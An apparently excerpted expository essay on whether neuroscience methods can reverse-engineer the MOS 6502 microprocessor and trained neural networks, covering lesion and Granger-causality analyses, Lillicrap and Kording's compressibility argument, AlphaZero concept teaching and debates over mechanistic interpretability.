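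The idea came from *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, a 2002 essay by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik. He imagined his colleagues studying a radio the way they study cells. They would collect many identical radios, fire metal particles at them from close range, and note which damaged parts went with which faults. For Lazebnik, people understand a radio when they can fix a broken one. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) similarly imagined a neuropsychologist examining a hundred computers that had been hit with a hammer. She finds that those with a faulty display share damage to the video card, but she still doesn't know how a computer works. Jonas and Kording thought a radio was too simple to compare to a brain, so they chose a processor and actually ran the experiment.

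### The chip and the standard of success

The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical version ran Atari's video game console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the packaging of several chips in hot acid and photographed the silicon through a microscope. According to Marginal Revolution's *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2016), they traced about 20,000 physical components from the photographs. This gave them the complete wiring of 3,510 transistors, which are switches that an electrical signal turns on or off. A simulation based on the wiring runs the original games and can record the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

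Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the three games as three behaviours. Nobody played the games, and the chip only started each one and drew more than 250 frames.

Jonas and Kording measured success against the explanation of a processor that engineering students learn. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the decoder makes the arithmetic unit add the contents of two registers, small stores that hold one byte each. The next instruction may write the result to memory.

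The arithmetic unit contains an adder made of one-bit adders, one for each column of a binary sum. Each one-bit adder takes two digits and any carry from the previous column, and produces a digit and a new carry, so 1 + 1 gives 0 and carries 1. It consists of logic gates, such as a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and each gate consists of a few transistors. A method of analysis would succeed if it led researchers towards this hierarchy, which explains how the chip computes without describing the transistors one by one.

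### Wiring without function

Many neuroscientists hope to map every connection in a brain, and such a map already existed for the chip. In earlier work, Jonas and Kording had written an algorithm that sorts the cells of a nervous system into types by their connections, and applied it to the part of the chip that contains three of the registers. It found several types of transistor. One type stored information from one clock tick to the next. Two others mostly served as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and another controlled when the registers exchanged data with the rest of the chip.

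These groups are real, but the word "type" is misleading because the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups differ in how the transistors connect to their surroundings. The sorting also does not explain how an inverter and a storage element work together to carry out an instruction. Jonas and Kording still consider wiring maps valuable, since the simulation depended on one. But neuroscience had no algorithm for inferring function from anatomy that did much more than sort cells into types.

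### The "Donkey Kong transistor"

A lesion study examines what an animal can no longer do after it loses part of its brain. Jonas and Kording damaged the simulated transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, then checked whether the chip still got as far as drawing the first frame of each game. For 1,565 transistors the damage made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors stopped two games when damaged, and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

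Suppose that one of the 186, transistor T, stops only Donkey Kong. A researcher might reason as follows:

1. With T stuck on, Donkey Kong doesn't start.
2. With T stuck on, Space Invaders and Pitfall do start.
3. So Donkey Kong needs a working T in order to start, and the other two games don't.
4. So T's function is specific to Donkey Kong.

The reasoning is sound as far as line 3, but line 4 doesn't follow. T might belong to one column of the adder, for example, and produce a false carry when stuck on. If Donkey Kong's opening instructions include an addition in which that column should not carry, the processor gets a wrong number, fetches its next instruction from the wrong place and never draws a frame. The other games may not perform such an addition before their first frame. T would then have the same function in all three games, although only Donkey Kong exposes the fault. The chip's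 makers cannot have designed any transistor for Donkey Kong, since the chip went on sale in 1975 and the game came out in 1981.

A different set of games would probably produce a different list. A different kind of damage might too, because forcing a transistor on can only matter when it would otherwise have been off. The 1,565 transistors that made no difference may have functions that the chip did not use before the first frame.

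Neuropsychologists often look for stronger evidence, called a double dissociation. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) describes this as a case where damage to one region disrupts one behaviour but not another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. Researchers then conclude that the two regions contribute independently. But two transistors would meet this standard if disabling one stopped only Donkey Kong and disabling the other stopped only Space Invaders, even if both belonged to the same adder.

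Jonas and Kording think that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been doing only one thing, such as the same arithmetic operation at every step. Damage that spoiled the result would then have pointed to the parts that do arithmetic. They add that neuroscientists face the same difficulty, because it is very hard to find a behaviour that uses only one of the brain's abilities.

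Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, turned Lazebnik's test of fixing a system into a formal definition. Someone has reverse-engineered a circuit if a short description of it lets them find the smallest set of changes that would make it behave in a different, chosen way. The lesion results fall short of this, because a researcher could use the list of 186 transistors to stop a game, but not to make the chip subtract where it used to add. Gurushankar and Grover proved that no general procedure can meet their definition for every possible system, but they also gave simple examples in which someone can meet it.

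### Tuning, correlations and rhythms

Neuroscientists also record single cells and look for tuning. Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a nerve impulse. They plotted how often each transistor switched against the brightness of the pixel that the game had just drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. The paper shows five of them, and none is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness.

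Jonas and Kording suspect that the transistors' tuning to brightness reflects different stages of the game. If a game draws mostly bright pixels during one stage and mostly dark ones during another, any transistor that is busier in one stage will appear to respond to brightness. The same could happen in a brain. A neuron may show tuning to a quantity because it computes that quantity, supplies something to the computation, or receives the result.

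Jonas and Kording next analysed how transistors switch together. In a sample of 64 transistors, almost every pair was close to uncorrelated, but the numbers that switched at the same moment were very different from those expected if the transistors worked independently. Recordings from neurons show the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong coordination across the group, and researchers often hope to learn from it how neurons interact. The chip produces nearly the same statistics from very simple interactions, so researchers can learn little from the statistics about what the interactions are for.

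Neuroscientists also measure the combined activity of many neurons in one place, which they call a local field potential. Jonas and Kording averaged the switching of neighbouring transistors to get an equivalent signal, and it looked much like a brain recording. Each region had its own rhythms, and the strength of the signal fell with frequency in roughly the way many researchers take as a sign of "criticality", a state balanced between order and disorder. But nothing suggests that the chip is in such a state, and its rhythms are by-products of a computation that repeats itself. Although they knew how the chip worked, Jonas and Kording admit that they had expected a few sharp peaks instead of this brain-like spread.

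### Influence and hidden signals

Granger causality is a method for estimating which brain regions influence which others. It compares two predictions of the activity in a region Y:

prediction A = a weighted sum of Y's past values

prediction B = a weighted sum of Y's past values and X's past values

If prediction B is better, then X "Granger-causes" Y. Jonas and Kording used a version of the method that also accounts for the other recorded regions. They applied it to five regions of the chip: two parts of the decoder, the status bits (which record facts about the last result, such as whether it was zero), some of the registers, and the accumulator, a special register for arithmetic.

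The method correctly found that the decoder influences the status bits and that the registers influence the accumulator. But in Donkey Kong it also indicated communication between the two parts of the decoder, which work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A researcher who didn't already know the chip could not have told the correct results from the mistakes. Even a perfect map of influences between regions would not identify an adder, because it would show which regions affect each other but not what any of them computes.

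The last analysis used all 3,510 transistors at once. Non-negative matrix factorisation looks for a few patterns of activity which, when added together in varying amounts, approximately reproduce the whole recording. In symbols,

X ≈ W × H,

where X is the table of every transistor's activity at every moment, W gives each transistor's share in each pattern, H gives the strength of each pattern at each moment, and W and H contain no negative numbers. Jonas and Kording used six patterns because six gave the most interpretable results. They then compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose engineers know. One pattern closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed a second clock signal that runs in the opposite phase. A third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it.

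These matches are real, and this analysis came closer than the others to something an engineer would recognise. But Jonas and Kording needed a list of known signals to identify the patterns. Knowing that the chip has a clock and uses its memory also explains little about how it processes information. They add that the method can only add patterns together, whereas transistors interact in more complicated ways, and that it cannot represent a hierarchy.

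### What the experiment supports

Jonas and Kording conclude that standard methods, used naively, fall well short of producing a satisfying understanding of the chip, and that the same methods may fall short with brains no matter how much data researchers collect. In their view, neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking". They recommend testing methods on systems that people already understand before trusting those methods on the brain. Researchers have since built similar tests, with known answers, for artificial networks.

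This is a narrower conclusion than some readers drew. A news report in Communications of the ACM concluded that nobody is close to duplicating the brain with electronics, which the experiment did not investigate. Jonas and Kording also did not argue that reverse engineering is impossible. Visual6502 had already reverse-engineered this chip, at least at the physical level, by recovering its wiring from photographs and building a working copy. Engineers can also go further, and *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) cites several methods that extract functional modules from an unorganised list of logic gates, including one that relies on templates.

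The experiment supports Hasson and colleagues' distrust of tuning in single units, but not their further claim that brains and large networks contain no readable rules. The chip contains many readable rules, including those of binary addition, and the methods did not reveal them. Failing to find rules in a network with similar methods is therefore very weak evidence that the network has none.

### Is a chip too unlike a brain?

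Engineers designed the chip, whereas brains evolved and learn. The chip carries out instructions one after another, while a brain does many things at once, and a typical neuron has orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. Jonas and Kording accept these differences and advise caution in generalising from one to the other. But they think most differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has one type of transistor instead of hundreds of types of neuron, few modules and no randomness, and because the experimenter can observe or change anything in it.

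This reply is only partly convincing. A system can be simpler than a brain and still be less suited to a particular method. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, points out that damage to a chip usually leaves a program either running or crashed, whereas damage to a brain tends to change behaviour more subtly. He describes an experiment on larval zebrafish swimming to hold their position against a simulated current. When the experimenters destroyed small groups of neurons whose activity tracked the swimming, some fish swam less vigorously, as expected, but damage to one area thought to be important for swimming made fish swim more often. Graded effects like these provide more information than a crash, though Benster doubts they are enough to explain how a brain works.

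The chip also differs from a trained network in where its instructions are stored. The program for Donkey Kong is in the game's memory, outside the processor, so no study of the transistors could have found it. In a trained network, the weights contain whatever the network has learned, and a lesion removes some of it. Looking for a part of a network that serves one task is therefore less absurd. But the adder is in the transistors, so this difference doesn't excuse the methods' failure to find it.

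Single lesions can also mislead in systems that were not designed. Fakhar and Hilgetag used simulated evolution to produce a small neural network and had it play Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and about 1,650 for a person. When they removed one unit and all 11 of its connections, the score hardly changed. But cutting just one of those connections, from the unit back to itself, did more damage than cutting any other connection in the network.

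A simpler case shows how single lesions can mislead. Suppose two units can each do the same job alone, so the network scores 1 if at least one works and 0 otherwise. Removing either unit changes nothing, so single lesions suggest that neither matters. Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages how much a unit adds to the score across many combinations of other working and damaged units. In the simple case, each unit gets a value of 0.5, because it adds 1 when the other is missing and 0 when the other is present. In their network, the unit that had seemed unimportant contributed the most. The method ranks the parts more fairly, but it does not show what they compute.

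### A game that nobody played

Another objection is that starting a game is hardly a behaviour. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues call the ten seconds of unattended activity a fragment that was unlikely to lead to understanding, however good the analysis. They don't think recording a complete game with a player would have helped much either, because the experimenters had no hypothesis about what the chip needed to do. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would begin with the game, noting how the figures move, how the score changes and how the screen responds to the joystick, and then ask how the chip produces each of these effects.

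Krakauer and colleagues' best example is the barn owl, which can locate a sound in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that a brain could use this difference by passing the signals from both ears through a series of delays to cells that respond only when two signals arrive together. Which cell responds then depends on the difference in arrival time, and therefore on the direction of the sound. Experimenters who knew what to look for later found much of this arrangement in the owl's brain. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have recognised it from recordings and anatomy alone.

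Jonas and Kording concede much of this. Their simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games for a reasonable time, and nobody had yet reconstructed the joystick hardware. They could in principle have written simple programs that made the chip do one kind of computation at a time, but they used only the games because biologists cannot reprogram an animal this way.

Studying the game would probably have helped, but perhaps less than Krakauer and colleagues suggest. A rising score implies that something in the machine can add, which is a reason to look for an adder. But many different processors could run the same game, and the cycle of fetching and decoding instructions is not specific to games. Krakauer and colleagues themselves report that gerbils and owls locate sounds by different procedures. Knowing the task narrows down the possible procedures, but researchers still have to look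 inside the system to find out which one it uses.

### Attempts with better methods

Kording returned to the chip a few years later in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (Wang and Kording, 2022). He and Wang disturbed each distinct transistor in turn and noted which others changed within half a clock cycle. They then trained a neural network to predict these effects from recordings of undisturbed activity, using pairs from one half of the transistors for training and testing it on pairs from the other half. In one stretch of the recording, only about 300 of some 36,000 pairs showed a genuine effect. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.01, the network scored 0.48 for Donkey Kong, compared with 0.13 for Granger causality. It did about as well on the other two games, which were not in its training data.

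That is a large improvement on one of the methods that had failed in 2017. But the network had to learn from thousands of known answers about the same chip, and nobody has such answers for a brain. It also identifies pairs of transistors, not registers or adders. The experiment also revealed a problem for lesion studies, which is that a lesion's apparent effect can depend on when the experimenter makes it. Disturbing one particular transistor affected a large part of the chip at one moment and hardly any of it at an earlier one.

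Computer engineers took a different approach. Zorn, Grossman and Ceze, in *Solver Aided Reverse Engineering of Architectural Features*, argue that the 2017 study lacked any prior idea of how a processor works, and that no amount of data could make up for this. They studied another chip, the Texas Instruments MSP430, from the outside. They specified the general form of an explanation and had a solver, a program that searches for a solution consistent with every measurement, fill in the details. For most arithmetic instructions it found short programs that agreed with the manufacturer's manual. (AI agents can now design experiments of this kind on processors, as *ProcReverser* (2026) describes.)

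Timing was harder to model. The solver took only seconds to find a model for single instructions, and that model fits on half a page. But the time an instruction takes can depend on what came before it, so some pairs of instructions took longer than the model predicted. One pair took seven clock cycles instead of six. Zorn and colleagues needed a day of computing to find a model that accounted for all of the nearly 12 million pairs they had measured, and that model consists of two tables with thousands of entries each. It was still wrong about some sequences of three instructions, and they judged that it gave a programmer no insight into the chip. Kording and Timothy Lillicrap later argued that a trained neural network may have no description much shorter than this sort of table.

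These attempts suggest that the original study lacked a theory more than it lacked data, and *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Jonas and Kording had made the point themselves when they wrote that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. Benster outlines how a patient experimenter might manage without that knowledge, by varying the inputs of a single transistor until its behaviour is understood, then doing the same for small groups until the logic gates are recognisable, and then for larger circuits such as the adder. The procedure requires control over the inputs of each part, which the simulated chip allows and a living brain mostly doesn't. It also requires a way to decide where one module ends and the next begins, and Benster notes that nobody knows whether the brain has such a hierarchy of modules. Researchers have the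 same control over an artificial network as over the simulated chip, but no engineer laid out the network's modules, so they have no list of parts to look for.

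## Lillicrap and Kording: trained networks may have no short description

The microprocessor had a short explanation, but the methods of neuroscience did not reveal it. Two years after that experiment, Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggested that a network trained on a complicated task may have no compact description. If so, better methods will not find one.

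Neither claim implies the other. The chip experiment tested methods, and its result would stand even if every brain and network had a simple plan inside. A method that recovered the adder from recordings would answer it. The 2019 argument could be right even if the methods were perfect, because it concerns the systems being studied. Answering it would take a description of a trained network that is short and can still do the network's job. The 2019 argument also makes failures harder to interpret. Jonas and Kording knew the chip contained an adder, so when the methods didn't find it, they knew the methods were at fault. A researcher who finds no readable procedure in a trained network cannot tell whether the method missed it or the network has none.

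### The argument and its examples

Lillicrap and Kording begin with a contrast from their own work. The code that defines an image recogniser and its training takes fewer than 100 lines, and they understand it well enough to teach it. The trained network has millions of weights, all open to inspection, yet they know nobody who feels they grasp how it tells a cat from a dog. They explain this by compressibility. A network is compressible if a much shorter description could replace it and perform as well. Their argument runs roughly as follows, though they leave the third step unstated:

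1. People understand a system in a meaningful way only if they have a compact description of it.
2. A network that does well in a complicated domain gets most of its knowledge from the world, and that part of the world is not compressible.
3. Any description that works as well as the network must contain this knowledge.
4. So no description of the trained network is both short enough to read and good enough to do its job.

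Lillicrap and Kording illustrate their point with tic-tac-toe and Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go, and players' long efforts to distil the game into books have largely failed. Lillicrap and Kording think this is because the rules of good play have a heavy tail, meaning that after any small number of rules, the remaining ones still carry a lot of information about how to play better.

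Everyday knowledge is also hard to describe compactly. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. Such facts do not follow from a general principle, and people are presumably not born knowing them. By one estimate people know about 30,000 categories of object, and they seem to know more than a megabyte of information about their own language. By contrast, Lillicrap and Kording expect compact models to succeed for the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which turns the eyes against the movement of the head to keep the view steady, because it deals with a simple part of the world.

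They also cite attempts to shrink networks, for example by distillation, in which engineers train a small network to imitate a large one. Such techniques could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 parameters, though Lillicrap and Kording mention one possible exception. A list of 100,000 numbers would fill a book without explaining how the network works. Researchers have struggled to translate even the much simpler networks that recognise handwritten digits into a form that people can read. Lillicrap and Kording therefore advise neuroscientists to study how brains learn.

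### Temperature in a gas

Many neuroscientists hope to describe the brain at a level between single cells and behaviour. Physics offers a precedent. Temperature and pressure summarise a gas well enough to predict and control it, even though nobody could list the state of every atom.

Lillicrap and Kording reply that the summary works because the atoms are all alike, are interchangeable, and soon lose any trace of their past. Each cell in a brain may be unique, and its state may depend on events as far back as birth. They accept that a lossy model of something like eye movement could be useful. But they think a compact model cannot perform a task such as object recognition, where the environment has no compact description.

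This removes one reason to expect a short description, but there are others. The transistors in the microprocessor aren't interchangeable either, since each has its own position in the wiring. The chip still has a short explanation because engineers can understand each level of its hierarchy without the one below. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge a similar possibility for real brains, which they write might be strongly modular and would then be easier to understand than artificial networks.

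Lillicrap and Kording also admit that someone may yet find a useful "intermediate language" for describing trained networks. Their test for such a language is strict, since it should let a programmer write a strong image recogniser or Go player without training one. A language that explained many of a network's decisions but could not be used to build the network would fail, though it might still be valuable.

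### Does an explanation have to be short?

Lillicrap and Kording's least defended premise is that understanding needs a compact description. They say compactness feels necessary to people who work on machine learning and has been necessary so far.

Other sciences accept explanations that no single model provides. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues point out that neuroscientists, for example, explain the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell, with a collection of models. Some describe the structure of the channels in the cell's membrane, others the voltage across it, and others the chemical signals that modify the channels. Colaço and his co-authors add that intelligibility comes in degrees and depends on the reader, so what baffles one generation of scientists may be routine for the next.

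A field can therefore understand something that none of its members could recite, but only if the long description divides into parts that people can study separately, as the chip's does. Whether a trained network divides in this way depends on how it is organised, which we can't determine from the amount of information it contains.

### Many possible games, few rules

Lillicrap and Kording connect the difficulty of Go partly to the number of possible games. Written out in full, that number would have more than 10^48 digits. They estimate the reasonably probable games more modestly, at 800 moves with 100 possibilities each:

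100^800 = 10^1600

A piece of knowledge that rules out half of these games leaves about 5 × 10^1599, so they call it essentially useless.

But a rule of play applies at every move. Suppose a short rule eliminates half of the possibilities each time. The number of games left is then

50^800 ≈ 10^1359,

so this one rule has cut the total by a factor of about 10^241. A rule that selected a single move in every position would leave one game, and the number of games says nothing about how long that rule must be. Addition has endlessly many inputs, and a child can learn the procedure. The same is true of some games. In one version of Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of two piles, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who can always leave the piles equal will win, however large they are.

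The remaining evidence comes from books and from the networks themselves. Generations of strong players looked for a short guide to perfect Go and did not find one. Their failure is a good reason to doubt that an easy one exists, but it does not prove that there is none.

### Where the complexity comes from

Go also fits poorly with the claim that a network's knowledge comes from a complicated world, because one of the Go programs that Lillicrap and Kording cite learned without any human games. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) are puzzled by AlphaZero, a related DeepMind program that also learned chess. AlphaZero started with the rules of the game and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe, and by playing against itself became a large network that plays better than any human. The knowledge in its weights did not come from a complicated world outside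 the game.

Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure of information, is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. AlphaZero contains hardly any information by this measure, because one could in principle reproduce its weights from the rules, the training code and a short random-number generator that supplies the same random choices. But this short description doesn't explain why AlphaZero made a particular move, because the only way to use it is to repeat the training.

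Finzi and colleagues therefore propose a measure that accounts for limited computing power. They illustrate the need for it with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. Patterns appear that move across the grid and collide in predictable ways. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell and ignore the patterns. An observer with less computing power does better to learn the kinds of pattern and how each behaves, which means learning more than the rules.

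Lillicrap and Kording may still be right about how hard Go is to summarise, because a compact source does not guarantee that a trained network will have a description that is both compact and quick to use. But their explanation, that the complexity came from the world, cannot be right for Go. It fits ImageNet much better, because the training recipe there includes more than a million photographs.

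### Procedures and facts

A telephone directory is mostly incompressible because no principle predicts a person's number, but one sentence can explain how to use it. A trained network could similarly apply a short procedure to a long list of facts, and we could then understand the procedure even though the facts are partly random. Farné and colleagues' work shows that one learner can acquire both rules and exceptions.

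Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found signs of such a division in language models. On general tests, language models' skill per parameter has doubled about every three and a half months. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. Li tested whether the same holds for facts, using 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Many were about when an institution was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Li excluded questions whose answers could be worked out by a rule.

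Larger models scored higher on factual knowledge, but newer models did not score detectably higher than older ones of the same size. Across 100 models with known release dates, the score rose by 0.0013 a month on a scale from 0 to 1, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The trend on general tests would have predicted a rise of 0.0129 a month. Li's explanation is that reasoning and following instructions are compressible skills, whereas facts take up a fixed amount of room. A founding year in the last five centuries takes about 9 bits to specify. Earlier studies estimate that networks store between 2 and 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so one such year uses between two and five parameters.

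The same arithmetic limits any memory. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) works through a case where every question has ten possible answers. Each answer takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so a 160-bit memory can hold about 48 independent answers, even on optimistic assumptions about how it finds them. A learner that has seen more facts than this must get some of them wrong.

Experiments that shrink trained models seem to suggest that reasoning is harder to compress than knowledge. *UniComp* (2026) compares several compression methods on the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B. After one kind of pruning, which removes weights from the network, the model kept 83.66 per cent of its performance on multiple-choice tests of knowledge but only 40.15 per cent on tests of reasoning. If reasoning is the compressible part, one might expect it to survive pruning better than knowledge does.

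The two results probably measure different things. Li compared separately trained models of different sizes, whereas pruning damages an existing model. A procedure can have a short description and still break when someone removes parts of the machinery that runs it. Damaging a single transistor often stopped all three games on the microprocessor, although the chip has a short explanation. The knowledge tests were also multiple-choice and presumably covered less obscure facts than Li's questions.

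Neither result brings a network close to a readable size. The 7-billion-parameter model is a tenth as large as its predecessor but still far too long to read. *SqueezeNet* (Iandola, Han and colleagues, 2016) had already matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet with a fiftieth of the parameters, and compressed the network to less than half a megabyte, 510 times smaller than AlexNet. Half a megabyte of text fills a book of about 250 pages. These figures show that the original networks were far larger than they needed to be and that the best known replacements are still too long for anyone to take in, but they cannot show how short a replacement could be.

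### Can the limit be proved?

Lillicrap and Kording suggested that researchers might look for a proof that some trained networks are impossible to understand. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, have proved a theorem in this direction. They consider explanations that are completely faithful, meaning that a fixed program could use the explanation to calculate the probability of every possible output as precisely as one likes. Leaving out small terms, the theorem states that

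average surprise + average length of the explanation ≥ average complexity of the correct outputs.

The surprise is high when the model gives the correct output a low probability, so a good model has low surprise. The complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the input. If the correct outputs are complex and the model is good, the explanation must be long.

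How much this rules out depends on the network's outputs. When a network sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, each answer takes about 10 bits, so the right-hand side of the inequality is small and an explanation can satisfy it easily. A move in Go takes fewer than 9 bits. The theorem therefore puts little limit on explanations of the two kinds of network that Lillicrap and Kording discuss most. It limits them more for models that write long texts or produce images, though some of the complexity of those outputs is unpredictable detail, which already adds to the surprise. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can calculate the complexity of a real environment in practice, and they hypothesise that tasks like writing are complex enough for the limit to matter.

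*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves a related result, that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. The paper measures a model's simplicity by the length of its shortest possible description, which may be far shorter than its weight file. A huge network that only added numbers would have a short, perfect explanation, which is consistent with the theorem.

Both results concern perfect explanations. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should stop aiming for perfect explanations and instead explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. Such an explanation cannot replace the network, so the 2019 argument does not apply to it either.

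### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess provides a test of how useful a partial description can be. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many correspondences between human chess concepts and patterns in AlphaZero's activity, although the program had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) then looked for concepts that people did not already have, and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

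They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activity. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so for any position there is a line of play it prefers and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues searched for the sparsest list of numbers v, one with as few large entries as possible, that satisfied

v · z_preferred ≥ v · z_rejected

at every step of the lines they compared. Here z is the list of activities in one layer of the network, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A direction that meets this condition is more strongly present in the plan AlphaZero chose than in the alternatives. (They reversed the inequality for plans whose purpose is to avoid something.) They took the positions from games in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, to favour ideas that the program had learned late.

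Most of the directions were of no use, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. First, they used each concept to pick out example positions, trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of them, and tested it on the rest. They kept a concept only if the earlier version had rarely agreed with the finished program on these positions before training and then learned from the examples. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept only the directions that patterns of activity from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct better than patterns from human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

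Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. The table shows how often they found AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | After studying the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

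Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoking a pawn move, and then retreated to the same square. The pawn's advance had weakened the black king enough for a queen sacrifice to work several moves later.

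The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. They had no comparison group, although the weaker versions of AlphaZero were compared with a group trained on random positions. The grandmasters also received no written rule. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to put into words without oversimplifying, and they describe one only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

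The experiment shows that people can learn something new from a network that helps them predict its choices. What they learned falls far short of replacing AlphaZero, so it is not the compact description that Lillicrap and Kording thought might not exist. The players also needed only a handful of examples because they already knew a great deal about chess, and the lesson would be useless to a beginner.

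### A terabyte in a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a blunter version of the argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a commentary for AI Frontiers. They criticise mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to identify the parts of a network responsible for a task and trace how those parts work together. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could reduce its behaviour to an explanation of less than a kilobyte, about a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, a much smaller, simpler model would have been enough.

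The inference is sound for an explanation that covers everything the model does. But few researchers hope to compress a terabyte into a kilobyte, a billionfold reduction. Most try to explain one behaviour at a time, and explaining in a paragraph how a model matches verbs to subjects does not imply that a paragraph could replace the model.

Their point about rare cases is stronger. They argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases where no simple rule gives the right answer. A simplified account drops these cases first, and they are often the dangerous ones. Studies of compression give this some support. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, cite earlier findings that compressed networks get disproportionately worse on rare examples, which an average score can hide. In their own experiments, they disabled parts of language models that retrieve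 a name from earlier in a sentence. For the same amount of damage, the rest of a 410-million-parameter model compensated for the whole loss, while a 12-billion-parameter model was left with about three quarters of it. Compressing those parts gave the same pattern, so a simplification that is harmless in a small model may be harmful in a large one.

Hendrycks and Hiscott disagree with Lillicrap and Kording about what to do instead. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule, and recommend looking for patterns across many units that correspond to properties such as honesty. Their comparison resembles the gas analogy that Lillicrap and Kording rejected in 2019. The two positions are compatible if the aim is only to detect or adjust a particular property, because Lillicrap and Kording denied that a middle-level description could perform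 the network's task but accepted that a lossy one might have practical uses.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the opposite view, that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. The linguist Christopher Potts (2025) answers the sceptics more informally in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He does not name Hendrycks and Hiscott, but he addresses the same worry, that faithful explanations of complex systems become too complex to use. He replies that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic, and designed and built by people, and that biologists have not given up on understanding living things.

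That reply misses the main point, because Lillicrap and Kording already assumed complete access to the network. A long list of random digits is also closed and fully open to inspection, yet it has no shorter description. Potts is more persuasive in answering Lillicrap and Kording's claim that methods for looking inside networks were far from helping practitioners improve them. He points out that in 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used such a method to find an image classifier that was among the best of its time on ImageNet. He concedes that he has no comparable success to report in AI safety.

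Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. Researchers at DeepMind, for example, spent months finding a group of units involved in a single task in a model with 70 billion parameters, and those units performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. A more recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), agrees that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete and take much more time and resources for large models. We would expect incomplete explanations if large networks had no compact description, but analysing the microprocessor also produced them, even though it had such a description.

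## The case for reverse engineering: networks contain readable mechanisms

Reverse engineering a trained network means using its weights and activity to identify the procedure it carries out. Incomplete explanations do not settle whether large networks contain readable mechanisms, so defenders of reverse engineering rely on the cases where it has worked. Most of these involve small networks or small parts of larger ones. But in the best of them, researchers have written the procedure as a formula, rebuilt part of the network by hand, or predicted mistakes that nobody had seen the network make.

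### Features and circuits in an image recogniser

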